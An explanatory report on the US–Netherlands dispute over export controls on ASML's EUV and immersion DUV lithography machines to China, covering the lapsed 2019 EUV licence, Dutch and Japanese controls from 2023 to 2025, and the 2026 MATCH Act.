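# The US–Netherlands dispute over ASML's chipmaking exports to China

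## ASML's machines and the blocked EUV sale to China, 2018–2020

ASML is a Dutch company that makes lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. Makers of the most advanced chips, including the processors that train and run AI systems, cannot do without them. Since 2018 the United States has pressed the Dutch government to keep a growing range of these machines out of China, arguing that China would use advanced chips for military purposes. Successive Dutch governments have gone along with much of this but insist that decisions about Dutch exports are theirs. China accuses the Netherlands of politicising trade. ASML drew 27 percent of its 2025 revenue from China, according to *New Momentum, Old Problems*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

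The dispute goes back to the sale of a single machine, and by late 2026 it had become unusually open. The MATCH Act, a US bill of April 2026, would have the Commerce Department apply American export controls to chipmaking equipment from allied countries whose own rules are weaker. On 18 November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) reported that the Dutch government had called that reach unacceptable between partners. Eight days later, with a vote in Congress approaching, The Hague Insider's *Netherlands draws red line over US MATCH Act* (2026) described one of the strongest Dutch warnings to Washington so far. Commentators also disagree about whether the controls work. Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango* presents equipment controls as the most decisive means of limiting China's chip production, while the CSIS analysts expect heavy-handed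 controls to speed up China's own toolmaking.

### How fine a line a machine can print

A lithography machine works like a projector. Light passes through a mask carrying the pattern for one layer of the chip, and optics shrink the image and focus it on a light-sensitive wafer. The machine then moves the wafer slightly and prints another copy, according to ASML's *Lithography principles*. Other tools etch the printed pattern and deposit new material, and the cycle repeats for the next layer. A modern chip may have fifteen to twenty layers and need around fifty rounds of lithography, according to *DSA-aware multiple patterning for the manufacturing of vias* (2019), a paper on the mathematics of dividing patterns among masks.

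Finer features allow more transistors to fit on a chip. Halving the size of the features in both directions fits four times as many into the same area, and smaller transistors generally use less energy each time they switch. Training an AI model consists largely of enormous numbers of multiplications and additions, many of them done at once, so the value of an AI chip depends heavily on how many arithmetic units it holds and how much electricity they use. A country restricted to coarser chips can still link more of them together, but this takes more silicon, more power and more time to move data between chips.

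Engineers measure fineness by the half-pitch, which is half the distance from the start of one line to the start of the next, or roughly the width of a line. The smallest half-pitch that a machine can print in one exposure follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how much light the optics can collect. The coefficient k1 sums up everything else about the process, such as the illumination and the light-sensitive coating, and ASML gives 0.25 as its physical limit. Two kinds of machine matter in this dispute. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between lens and wafer, which lifts the aperture to 1.35. EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and the standard models have an aperture of 0.33. With k1 at 0.3 for both:

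Immersion DUV: 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 43 nanometres

EUV: 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 12 nanometres

The EUV wavelength is about fourteen times shorter, but the aperture is also four times smaller, so resolution improves by a factor of about 3.5. Actual products come close to these figures. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* gives a resolution of 38 to 40 nanometres for that immersion machine, which implies a k1 a little under 0.3. ASML's *EUV lithography systems* gives 13 nanometres for its standard EUV machines. Even at the physical limit of k1, a single immersion exposure can resolve no finer than about 36 nanometres.

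Nikon of Japan also sells immersion machines, but only ASML sells EUV machines, partly because the physics makes them hard to build. Air and glass absorb EUV light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, so the process has to run in a vacuum with mirrors instead of lenses. According to ASML, a laser makes the light by firing two pulses at a flying drop of tin and vaporising it, up to 50,000 times a second. The mirrors are smooth to less than the thickness of an atom. If one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high, according to ASML's *Lenses and mirrors*. ASML bought Cymer, a light-source specialist, to speed up the work, and says it spent more than €6 billion on EUV research over 17 years. *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension*, a trade report from January 2020, put the development cost nearer €10 billion.

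### Getting fine lines from a coarser machine

A chipmaker without EUV can still get past the 43-nanometre limit by building one fine layer out of several coarser steps, a technique called multi-patterning. In the simplest form, the machine prints every other line with one mask and the lines between them with a second. Another form needs only one exposure for the lines. The chipmaker coats the sides of each printed line with a thin film, then etches the line away, leaving two narrow walls in its place. Repeating the process turns two walls into four. The Belgian research institute imec's *EUV lithography weighing the options for future logic and memory applications* describes this quadrupling as one lithography step followed by extra rounds of deposition and etching.

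In the worked example, doubling takes immersion DUV from 43 nanometres to roughly 21, and quadrupling takes it to roughly 11, in theory slightly finer than a single EUV exposure. The imec researchers give the example of lines 32 nanometres apart (a half-pitch of 16), which suit the industry's "5-nanometre" generation, a name that does not mean any line on the chip measures 5 nanometres. Doubling reaches only about 21, so immersion DUV needs quadrupling to print such lines, whereas imec printed them with a single EUV exposure in 2017.

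A chip of the 7-nanometre generation takes 34 lithography steps with immersion multi-patterning and 9 with EUV alone, according to an ASML count in Semiconductor Engineering's *7nm lithography choices*. ASML had an interest in the comparison because it wanted customers to move to EUV, and the same article noted that EUV was not yet ready for mass production. Still, nobody in the trade seems to doubt that EUV reduces the number of steps. Extra steps raise costs because they require more masks and take up machine time that could be used to print other chips.

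Alignment is the harder problem, and *DSA-aware multiple patterning* lists it as one of the technique's main drawbacks. Features from the second mask must land exactly between features from the first. Even when a single exposure produces the lines, the chipmaker needs further exposures to cut them in the right places. The accuracy of this alignment, called overlay, is 2.5 nanometres for the NXT:2000i, which is about 6 percent of the width of a 43-nanometre line but nearly a quarter of an 11-nanometre one.

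Misplaced features ruin chips, and the losses compound with each lithography step. If each step spoiled an illustrative 1 percent of the good chips left on a wafer, about 91 percent would survive 9 steps and about 71 percent would survive 34.

So advanced chips can still be made without EUV, but they are scarcer and more expensive. Chinese firms have since turned to multi-patterning on older immersion machines. Chipmakers that have EUV still need the older machines too. Even on a 3-nanometre chip from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, EUV prints only a handful of critical layers and immersion tools print most of the rest, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined*.

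### The legal tools

An export licence is a government's permission to ship a controlled product to a foreign buyer. The Dutch government decides on ASML's licences case by case before the goods leave, according to *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Kaag, 2020), written answers to members of parliament from Sigrid Kaag, the trade minister at the time.

ASML needed a licence to send EUV machines to China because of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement from the mid-1990s under which 42 states keep a common list of weapons and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. EUV machines were on the list, and China is not a member. The arrangement covers only which goods need a licence. Each member decides for itself whether to grant one, so the United States had no vote on Dutch licences. Adding anything to the list requires consensus among all 42 members. Russia, a member,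 has vetoed updates since 2022, according to the Just Security article, so governments that want to control newer technology now act outside the arrangement.

Sources disagree on whether states may impose export controls beyond the Wassenaar list. The CSIS analysts write that the Netherlands and Japan cannot. Kaag told parliament in April 2020 that states are free to add national rules, and that the EU regulation on dual-use goods leaves member states room to do so. The Dutch government later introduced its own licence requirements for immersion DUV, which supports Kaag's position. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) describes the most recent of these. The obstacles that CSIS lists are better read as political and legislative.

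American law can restrict exports of foreign-made products in two ways. One is the de minimis threshold. If controlled US components make up at least a set share of a product's value, the exporter needs an American licence as well as any licence from its own government. American officials applied a 25 percent threshold to ASML's EUV sale to China, rather than the zero threshold that Kaag mentioned in her answers for countries under a US arms embargo or with a record of supporting terrorists. For a machine worth $150 million, the 25 percent threshold is $37.5 million of controlled US components.

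The other is the foreign direct product rule, under which the United States claims jurisdiction over goods that foreign firms make with American technology or software, even if those goods contain few or no American parts. It can therefore cover many more goods than a rule based on counting components. Its scope depends on the products, buyers and destinations that US officials specify, and in 2019 no version of it blocked the shipment of an EUV machine from Veldhoven to China.

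### The licence that lapsed

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. ASML has never named the buyer, but press reports identified it as Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The main source for what followed is Reuters' January 2020 investigation, *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, which relied largely on unnamed officials.

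US officials first looked for a way to block the sale outright. Two sources told Reuters that the Commerce Department audited the EUV machine to see whether it held enough American content, and one of them said it fell below the 25 percent threshold. The result rests on that one source, but it is consistent with the trade report's observation that the vast majority of the machine's parts came from Europe, and with Washington's next step, which was to lobby.

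American and Dutch officials held at least four rounds of talks. Some took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019, and Pentagon officials set out the security risks to their Dutch counterparts. In The Hague on 3 June 2019, the US secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, publicly asked allies not to "do anything that would endanger our shared security interest", without mentioning chip equipment. He also privately urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale, according to three of Reuters' sources.

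The licence expired unused on 30 June. On 18 July Rutte visited the White House, where the deputy national security adviser, Charles Kupperman, raised the matter with Dutch officials and Rutte received an intelligence report on what China might do with ASML's technology. A renewal would normally have come within eight weeks of the licence expiring, but the Dutch licence database showed none.

When news of the delay broke in November 2019, ASML disputed that lobbying had caused it. Its spokeswoman said that a renewal request was with the Dutch authorities and that ASML could not ship until they decided, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch chip maker ASML denies reports delayed China order is due to*. This did not explain why the authorities were taking so long. In January 2020 the American ambassador, Pete Hoekstra, said on the record that EUV was "particularly sensitive technology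 that does not belong in certain places", while his Chinese counterpart, Xu Hong, warned of damage to relations if the Dutch gave way, according to WorldECR's *US puts pressure on Netherlands to block 'sensitive technology' exports to China* (2020). Rutte replied that the ambassadors could express their views but that these were "not decisive", according to Bloomberg's *ASML CEO dismisses U.S.-China tensions as headache for business*. The sequence of events makes American influence very likely, but it cannot show whether Rutte's government yielded to an ally, came to share its assessment after reading the intelligence, or both.

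The Dutch government did not formally refuse the application. In October 2020, sixteen months after the licence expired, Kaag (2020) still treated the application as pending in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*. She told parliament that the cabinet never discusses such applications, but made a one-time exception in a confidential annex for members only. An undecided application was useful to a government between two large trading partners because it kept the machine in the Netherlands without a public ruling against China.

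In June 2026, after Bloomberg reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, feared an EUV tool had reached China, ASML said it had never shipped one there, nor any component specially designed for one (Shah, Dey and Peverieri, *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma, told parliament in July that the authorities saw no grounds for enforcement action at that point (*Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)*, 2026).

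Washington had to persuade the Dutch government because only the Dutch could legally block the sale. ASML assembled the machine in the Netherlands, its American content was apparently too low to trigger US jurisdiction, and the Wassenaar Arrangement left the licensing decision to the Dutch. They could also agree at little cost to ASML, which sold 26 EUV systems in 2019 and could not meet demand for more. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected "zero impact" on the company's finances because a machine that could not go to one country would go to another.

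American officials could, however, change their own thresholds. By November 2019 the Commerce Department was considering a threshold below 25 percent for some cases, Reuters reported. When Dutch members of parliament asked in February 2020 what the government would do about such plans, Kaag answered that it would not act on unconfirmed reports. The MATCH Act would lower the threshold to zero for the equipment it covers.

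ASML's main business in China was in DUV machines, which American rules still did little to restrict. In October 2020 the company said it needed a US licence only for systems or parts shipped directly from the United States to restricted Chinese firms, according to Caixin Global's *Chip equipment giant ASML says some sales to China don't require US* (2020). ASML could therefore keep shipping DUV machines from the Netherlands without a US licence. China accounted for about 21 percent of its revenue that quarter.

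## Dutch and Japanese controls on DUV machines, 2022–2025

The United States extended its export rules to ASML's DUV business in stages. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that writes export rules, restricted sales to China of advanced computing chips and equipment for making them. Its new list of chipmaking tools covered machines for depositing thin films, not lithography machines. But BIS also required licences for American goods bound for factories making advanced-node chips, and for Americans who helped those factories with foreign goods. Its current definition of advanced-node chips includes processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or finer, flash memory with at least 128 layers, and the densest kinds of working memory.

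BIS received 43 relevant comments on the October 2022 rule and answered those about chipmaking equipment a year later in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). Many commenters objected to the United States acting alone. They argued that foreign suppliers could fill the gap and would have a reason to design American parts out of their products. BIS replied that the security risk was too urgent to wait for the Wassenaar Arrangement, though it was still seeking agreement from allies. The relevant allies for lithography were the Netherlands and Japan, home to the only two makers of immersion machines.

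The United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal in late January 2023, according to DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news outlet. They published no joint text, so outsiders can infer its terms only from the national rules that followed.

### The Japanese and Dutch lists

Japan's trade ministry released the amendment to its export rules on 31 March 2023, according to *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, by the lawyers Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023). *Updated Japanese Export Controls on High-Performance Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, CSIS's translation of the official texts, shows that the ministry issued the final documents on 23 May and that they took effect on 23 July. The list has 23 types of equipment. Eleven are for deposition, four are for lithography, and the rest clean, etch, heat or inspect wafers, according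 to the IEA's *Export controls on items for the manufacturing of semiconductors*. Tom's Hardware's *Japan Officially Restricts Sales of Chipmaking Equipment to China*, which relied on another trade report, says the list included all immersion machines.

Japanese exporters need a licence for every destination, but Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* describes a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories, including the United States, South Korea and Taiwan. The rules do not name China, but according to Deloitte's *Japan Enacts New Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment and Technology* (2023), they followed talks with the United States and the Netherlands about restricting exports to China. China announced curbs on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, in what Nordot called apparent retaliation for the American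 restrictions.

Trade minister Liesje Schreinemacher announced the Dutch measure in a letter to parliament on 8 March 2023, published as the Tweede Kamer's *Wapenexportbeleid* (2023). She would have preferred a Wassenaar control but thought a consensus that included Russia was unlikely, so she used a national list. The order, *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (2023), appeared in the government gazette, the Staatscourant, on 30 June and took effect on 1 September.

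### How overlay separates the models

Under the Dutch order, a DUV machine needs an export licence if it meets two conditions. The first is a resolution of 45 nanometres or finer, calculated with the half-pitch formula and k1 fixed at 0.25. Turning the formula round gives the aperture a machine needs to reach that figure:

0.25 × 193 / 45 ≈ 1.07

Among machines working at 193 nanometres, only immersion machines meet the first condition, with a resolution of about 36 nanometres. Dry machines have only air between lens and wafer, so their numerical aperture cannot exceed 1, which is too low to meet it.

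The second condition separates newer immersion machines from older ones by their "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a machine aligns a new pattern with one that the same machine printed earlier. The chuck is the table that holds the wafer. The 2023 order covered machines with an overlay of 1.50 nanometres or less. ASML places the NXT:2000i and all later immersion models in this group, so the 2.5 nanometres given earlier for the NXT:2000i must be a broader measure of alignment. The NXT:1970i and 1980i fall in the next band, from above 1.50 to 2.40 nanometres.

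The thresholds matter because multi-patterning depends on precise alignment. On an 11-nanometre line, a 1.5-nanometre error is about 14 percent of the width, and a 2.4-nanometre error is about 22 percent. A factory with the older machines can attempt the same chips but should expect more of them to be defective. In 2024 the Dutch government extended its controls to the second band because those machines could also help to make advanced chips with military uses.

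### The reasons each government gave

Schreinemacher's letter listed three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of military and other unwanted uses, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and preserving Dutch technological leadership. The order's legal basis is public security, because the EU regulation allows national controls only for public security or human rights. The order applies to every destination outside the EU and names no country. The Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023) calls it "country-neutral". Officials weigh each application by product, buyer, use and destination. They expected 24 applications at the start and about 20 a year after that.

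BIS named China throughout. In its 2023 rule, it cited China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which it described as deliberately blurring the line between commercial and military work. BIS argued that AI running on advanced chips would improve military planning, logistics and electronic warfare, and it pointed to China's goal of having forces by 2027 that could deter American intervention in a Taiwan Strait crisis. It also cited mass surveillance and other human rights abuses.

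The US and Dutch governments agreed that advanced chips posed a military danger, but they differed over how openly to treat China's industrial ambitions as a danger too. By December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), BIS was presenting China's drive for an "independent and controllable" chip industry as a threat in its own right. The Dutch orders contain no statement this direct. The Dutch government also reviews each sale on its merits, so it can approve a machine for a factory making ordinary chips.

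### Washington reaches the older machines

The 2023 Dutch order did not require a licence to export the NXT:1970i or 1980i. BIS sought to cover them in a rule released on 17 October 2023 and effective from 17 November. The rule cut the de minimis threshold to zero for immersion machines in the 1.50–2.40 nanometre band going to factories that developed or produced advanced-node chips. Any controlled American content therefore brought such a sale under US rules, whereas the threshold for the EUV machine was 25 percent.

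The US Bureau of Industry and Security added an exception for machines shipped from a country that had put the same equipment on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore license the older models itself or leave the decision to the US government. In the meantime, the American rule affected only "a limited number of advanced production facilities", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

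That statement, dated 1 January 2024, mainly concerned newer machines. The Dutch government had partly withdrawn a licence to ship NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i systems during 2023, which affected a small number of Chinese customers. The machines cost €80 million to €90 million each, and Bloomberg attributed the decision to American pressure, according to DutchNews' *ASML says Dutch government partly withdrew export licence* (2024). ASML confirmed the withdrawal but gave no reason. The 2023 order allows the minister to revoke a licence on grounds of foreign and security policy, so the withdrawal required no new law.

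The Dutch order had required licences since September 2023 and contained no ban, although DutchNews also relayed a claim that a formal ban began on 1 January 2024. ThePrint (2024) reported that Chinese customers had already heard not to expect licences for these models from that date. Case-by-case licensing had come close to a ban on sales of the newest immersion machines to China.

The Dutch government took over export licensing for ASML's older NXT:1970i and 1980i machines from the United States on 7 September 2024, a day after publishing the change in the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024). ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. Legally, the change was broader, because the American rule had covered only advanced factories, while the Dutch rule covered every buyer outside the EU. The Government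 of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024) states that this, too, was not an export ban. ASML's forecast makes sense only if it expected the Dutch government to keep approving most sales.

### The exemption of December 2024 and the Dutch additions of 2025

On 2 December 2024 BIS issued two foreign direct product rules, with compliance due by 31 December. One covers the most sensitive chipmaking equipment for any buyer in China. The other covers a wider range of equipment for particular companies that BIS marks on its Entity List, a register of foreign organisations subject to special licence requirements. Both can apply to a foreign-made machine that contains a single chip made with American tools. BIS told exporters to assume that any chip was made with such tools, so the rules could apply to practically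 every modern chipmaking machine.

BIS then exempted 33 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, from most of these requirements because their governments belong to bodies such as the Wassenaar Arrangement and can legally control the equipment themselves. ASML would still need an American licence to ship an NXT:1980i to one of the marked companies from a country outside a designated group of close American partners. Because the exemption is part of BIS's own rule, Washington can withdraw it without Dutch consent.

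Six weeks later the Dutch government published its own additions, which took effect on 1 April 2025. The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added measuring and inspection tools, more deposition and cleaning equipment, and software that optimises DUV masks. It cited the latest technological insights as the reason for the changes and did not mention the United States, but several entries closely match the American list of December. For instance, both lists cover machines that lay down insulating films with a dielectric constant above 40 in holes about 200 times as deep as they are wide. It is very unlikely that the two governments chose the same figures while working entirely separately.

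The newer immersion machines came under the EU's common control list on 15 November 2025, according to the Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025). The older NXT:1970i and 1980i stayed on the Dutch national list. A future Dutch government could lift the controls on these two models by ministerial order, but it could no longer act alone to lift those on the newer machines.

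| In force | Government | Machines covered | Buyers covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | United States | Listed deposition tools; other American goods for advanced-node production | Countrywide for listed tools; otherwise by what the factory makes |
| 23 July 2023 | Japan | 23 equipment types, reportedly including all immersion DUV | All countries, with a simpler procedure for 42 countries and territories |
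| 1 September 2023 | Netherlands | Immersion DUV with overlay up to 1.50 nm (NXT:2000i and later) | All buyers outside the EU |
| 17 November 2023 | United States | Foreign-made immersion DUV with overlay of 1.50–2.40 nm (NXT:1970i, 1980i) and any controlled US content | Advanced-node factories, whether named or not |
| 7 September 2024 | Netherlands | The same 1.50–2.40 nm band | All buyers outside the EU |
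| 2 December 2024 | United States | Foreign-made tools containing chips made with US technology | Countrywide for the most sensitive tools, named companies for others; Dutch and Japanese exports largely exempt |
| 1 April 2025 | Netherlands | Inspection, deposition and cleaning tools, throughput upgrades, mask software | All buyers outside the EU |
| 15 November 2025 | European Union | Immersion DUV with overlay up to 1.50 nm moves to the common list | All buyers outside the EU |

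### The surge in sales to China

Chinese chipmakers had months of warning before the controls took effect. Japan released its list almost four months before enforcing it. The Dutch licence requirement took effect nearly six months after Schreinemacher's letter, and ASML then held a licence for some shipments during the rest of 2023.

China's share of ASML's system sales was 14 percent in 2022, 29 percent in 2023, 41 percent in 2024 and 33 percent in 2025, according to the company's annual results. These figures exclude servicing, which is why the 2025 share is higher than the 27 percent of total revenue given earlier. Chinese purchases of systems rose from about €2 billion in 2022 to about €9 billion in 2024, so the share grew at least partly because China bought more.

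ThePrint reported that ASML expected Chinese customers to provide almost half its sales in the second half of 2023, when the Dutch requirement took effect and the end-of-year cut-off approached. The timing suggests stockpiling, since a chipmaker that expects to lose access to a machine has good reason to buy it early, even before it has a factory ready.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, gave another explanation in October 2023. He said the company had met less than half of Chinese demand for two years because it could not build enough machines. When customers elsewhere postponed deliveries, ASML shipped systems that Chinese firms had ordered in 2022 or earlier. Those orders came before the Dutch announcement, so they could not have been a rush to beat the September deadline.

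The backlog explains how ASML could deliver so much so quickly, but not why Chinese firms had ordered so much. By 2022 they had seen the Dutch government withhold an EUV machine, and they could reasonably fear that it would restrict DUV machines too. The surge continued after the deadline, and China still provided nearly half of system sales in the first nine months of 2024. Chinese buyers could no longer expect licences for the newest immersion models by then, so much of that demand must have been for older and less advanced machines. Some of those buyers may have been preparing for further controls, while others were building factories for ordinary chips. Stockpiling very probably contributed to the peak, but annual sales figures cannot show how much.

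### What the controls left open

Chinese firms could still buy the NXT:1970i and 1980i if the Dutch government granted a licence. Immersion machines with an overlay above 2.40 nanometres, and dry DUV machines, remained outside the Dutch lithography controls.

The other gap concerned machines already installed in China. American law restricts servicing as well as sales. American toolmakers need a licence to supply parts or software for advanced-node production in China, and the restrictions on Americans' activities also cover servicing foreign equipment there. BIS added installation to the restricted activities in 2023. In December 2024 it clarified that software keys, which unlock a program or machine or renew its use, need the same authorisation as the product itself.

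The Dutch orders control exports of machines, specially designed parts, software and technology. They contain no general ban on repairing machines already in China, so ASML's engineers can do this work, though the company may need a licence to send spare parts for a controlled model. According to Deloitte, Japan's controls also apply to equipment and associated technology. In 2023, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted Americans working for companies based in allied countries from its restrictions, so ASML could use American staff for repairs.

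The controls the Netherlands added in 2025 narrowed this gap slightly. They require a licence for equipment that raises the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1 percent or more. This requirement does not cover routine maintenance, which keeps a machine at its existing output. Chinese factories depend heavily on this maintenance, and the sponsors of the MATCH Act sought to stop it.

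## The MATCH Act and the dispute over who controls Dutch exports

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would cover both servicing and the older immersion machines. It would give American officials a fixed period to persuade allies to adopt US controls on chipmaking equipment. If an ally did not adopt them, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to that country's exports. As of 5 December 2026, the bill was not yet law. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill but had not released the final text.

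The House has worked from several versions of the bill. The original, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), gave allies 150 days. On 20 April, Michael Baumgartner, a congressman from Washington State, extended this to 240 days and softened other terms in his *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026). In June, his *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding a very similar text to the defence bill.

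### From the review to the deadline

Under the June text, BIS and the State Department would have 90 days to list "key chokepoint" equipment. A tool qualifies if no "country of concern" makes it in high volume with capabilities comparable to those of American and allied products. The countries of concern are China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and the secretary of state can add others.

Some equipment goes on the list whatever the review finds. The original bill included every immersion DUV machine "regardless of overlay". The June text seems to do the same by citing the US control-list entry for less precise lithography machines while setting aside one of the entry's technical conditions, apparently the one on overlay. If so, the Dutch thresholds of 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres would no longer determine which immersion machines China can buy.

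Officials would also list "key" factories, which include Chinese plants making advanced-node chips and any plant belonging to a Chinese toolmaker. The original bill named five chip companies (CXMT, Hua Hong, Huawei, SMIC and YMTC) and ten toolmakers. The June text names no companies but refers to a section of the fiscal 2023 defence act that covers SMIC and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC. Huawei and Hua Hong would therefore come under the factory controls only if their plants made advanced-node chips or chipmaking tools.

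Talks with allies would start as soon as the bill became law. American officials would ask each ally for a countrywide control on the listed equipment, with a presumption of denial. Under that presumption, licensing officials refuse an application unless the exporter makes an exceptional case. Allies would apply the same presumption to nearly everything shipped to the key factories and would require licences for servicing there. They could use their own legal wording if it had "the same practical effect".

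Factories in China that foreign companies already own and run are exempt from the countrywide control. The memory plants of South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix would presumably qualify. A new foreign-owned factory would not, and an existing one would lose the exemption if a Chinese company bought it.

At the deadline, officials must either certify to Congress that every supplier country has adopted the controls or name those that have not. The commerce secretary can extend the deadline once, for up to 60 days, by certifying that the delay serves national security and that an ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps". The law would expire after five years, although companies' existing obligations would continue.

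If the president signed the defence bill on 31 December 2026, the dates would be:

| Step | Original bill | June text |
|---|---|---|
| Review of equipment and factories | 1 March 2027 (60 days) | 31 March 2027 (90 days) |
| Account to Congress of the talks | 31 March 2027 (90 days) | 30 April 2027 (120 days) |
| Deadline for allies | 30 May 2027 (150 days) | 28 August 2027 (240 days) |
| Deadline with the full waiver | 28 August 2027 (240 days) | 27 October 2027 (300 days) |
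| Expiry | 31 December 2031 | 31 December 2031 |

In 2023 the Dutch government took 177 days to get from Schreinemacher's letter to a licence requirement in force, even though it had already reached a deal with Washington. At that pace it would miss the 150-day deadline but meet the 240-day one.

### What happens to an ally that does not match

The Commerce Department would itself apply the countrywide control to equipment shipped from that country to China. It would also ban exports from that country to the key factories, which is stricter than the presumption of denial that a cooperating ally would have to adopt.

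The bill claims jurisdiction over foreign machines through its definition of an "applicable item". A machine qualifies if it contains any controlled American content, which makes the de minimis threshold zero rather than the 25 percent of the EUV case. It also qualifies if it contains a chip that officials presume was designed or made with American technology.

Officials could also pressure ASML through its suppliers, without claiming jurisdiction over the whole machine. The June text allows them to restrict the use of essential components already under American jurisdiction, and it requires the review to consider DUV light sources, optics and lasers. ASML's light-source subsidiary, Cymer, is in San Diego. Washington could let Cymer ship a light source to Veldhoven on the condition that ASML keep the finished machine out of China. The text also suggests removing exemptions for allied countries,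 such as the one that has covered most Dutch and Japanese exports since December 2024.

Every version defines servicing broadly, covering installation, calibration, repair, software updates, training and remote troubleshooting. The original bill required officials to deny licences for such work at the listed factories. Baumgartner's versions still require a licence but no longer require officials to deny it. This change may be smaller than it looks, because both versions also require officials to certify that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". That phrase most naturally refers to the presumption of denial for exports in the preceding clause.

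### Where the bill stands in Congress

Baumgartner submitted his June amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments members may debate. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by mid-July lawmakers were moving to put the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips into the defence bill, and that Beijing had denounced the measures. In October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared a defence bill that the full House had passed with one that had cleared only the Senate Armed Services Committee. The June amendment is the best guide to what the House wanted, but the House may not have passed that exact wording.

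The Senate Banking Committee oversees export controls. Its chairman, Tim Scott, first signalled his support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval the bills needed to join the package, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), an article on a Pakistani technology site that drew on Bloomberg's reporting. Bloomberg expected the package within days.

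Faisal reports a 150-day deadline for allies, as in the original bill, but also says negotiators replaced an outright ban on servicing with a licence requirement, as in Baumgartner's versions. Either the negotiators restored the shorter deadline or the figure in the article is out of date. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so any wording in the final package will probably become law. Measures can still be dropped before then, as happened in 2025, when Nvidia, with White House backing, successfully lobbied to remove a similar bill on AI chips.

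### The Dutch objection

Dutch ministers object both to the bill's scope and to Washington making the decision. Sjoerdsma told parliament on 26 November that the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). He added that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", an objection that would apply even if his government thought the controls sensible.

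Sjoerdsma had gone to Washington in June, the second trip by Dutch cabinet members in a short period. He seemed mainly irritated after meeting his American counterpart, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). The Netherlands joined a US chip pact the same month, so it was still willing to cooperate with Washington on chips by agreement. In September, Prime Minister Rob Jetten was confident of a compromise, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten* (2026).

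By late November the government was campaigning more openly. The cabinet had taken the issue to Brussels, according to DutchReview's *Dutch cabinet goes all in to block US law that threatens ASML*. Jetten called the bill "disproportionate and unacceptable" and promised to raise it with President Donald Trump at the December G20 summit in Miami (Faisal, 2026, *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*). On 2 December, beside President Emmanuel Macron in Paris, he called the restrictions "extremely unwise". *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reported the remark and described the two countries as joining forces.

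The lower house of the Dutch parliament then wrote directly to Congress, which Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer vraagt VS exportbeperkingen ASML te stoppen* (2026) described as an unusual step. The house argued that Washington risked undermining the technological advantage it wanted to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). The Hague Insider's *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML* (2026) reported on 5 December that Jetten had announced his own appeal to Congress shortly after the letter. He had French backing by then but was still seeking wider European support.

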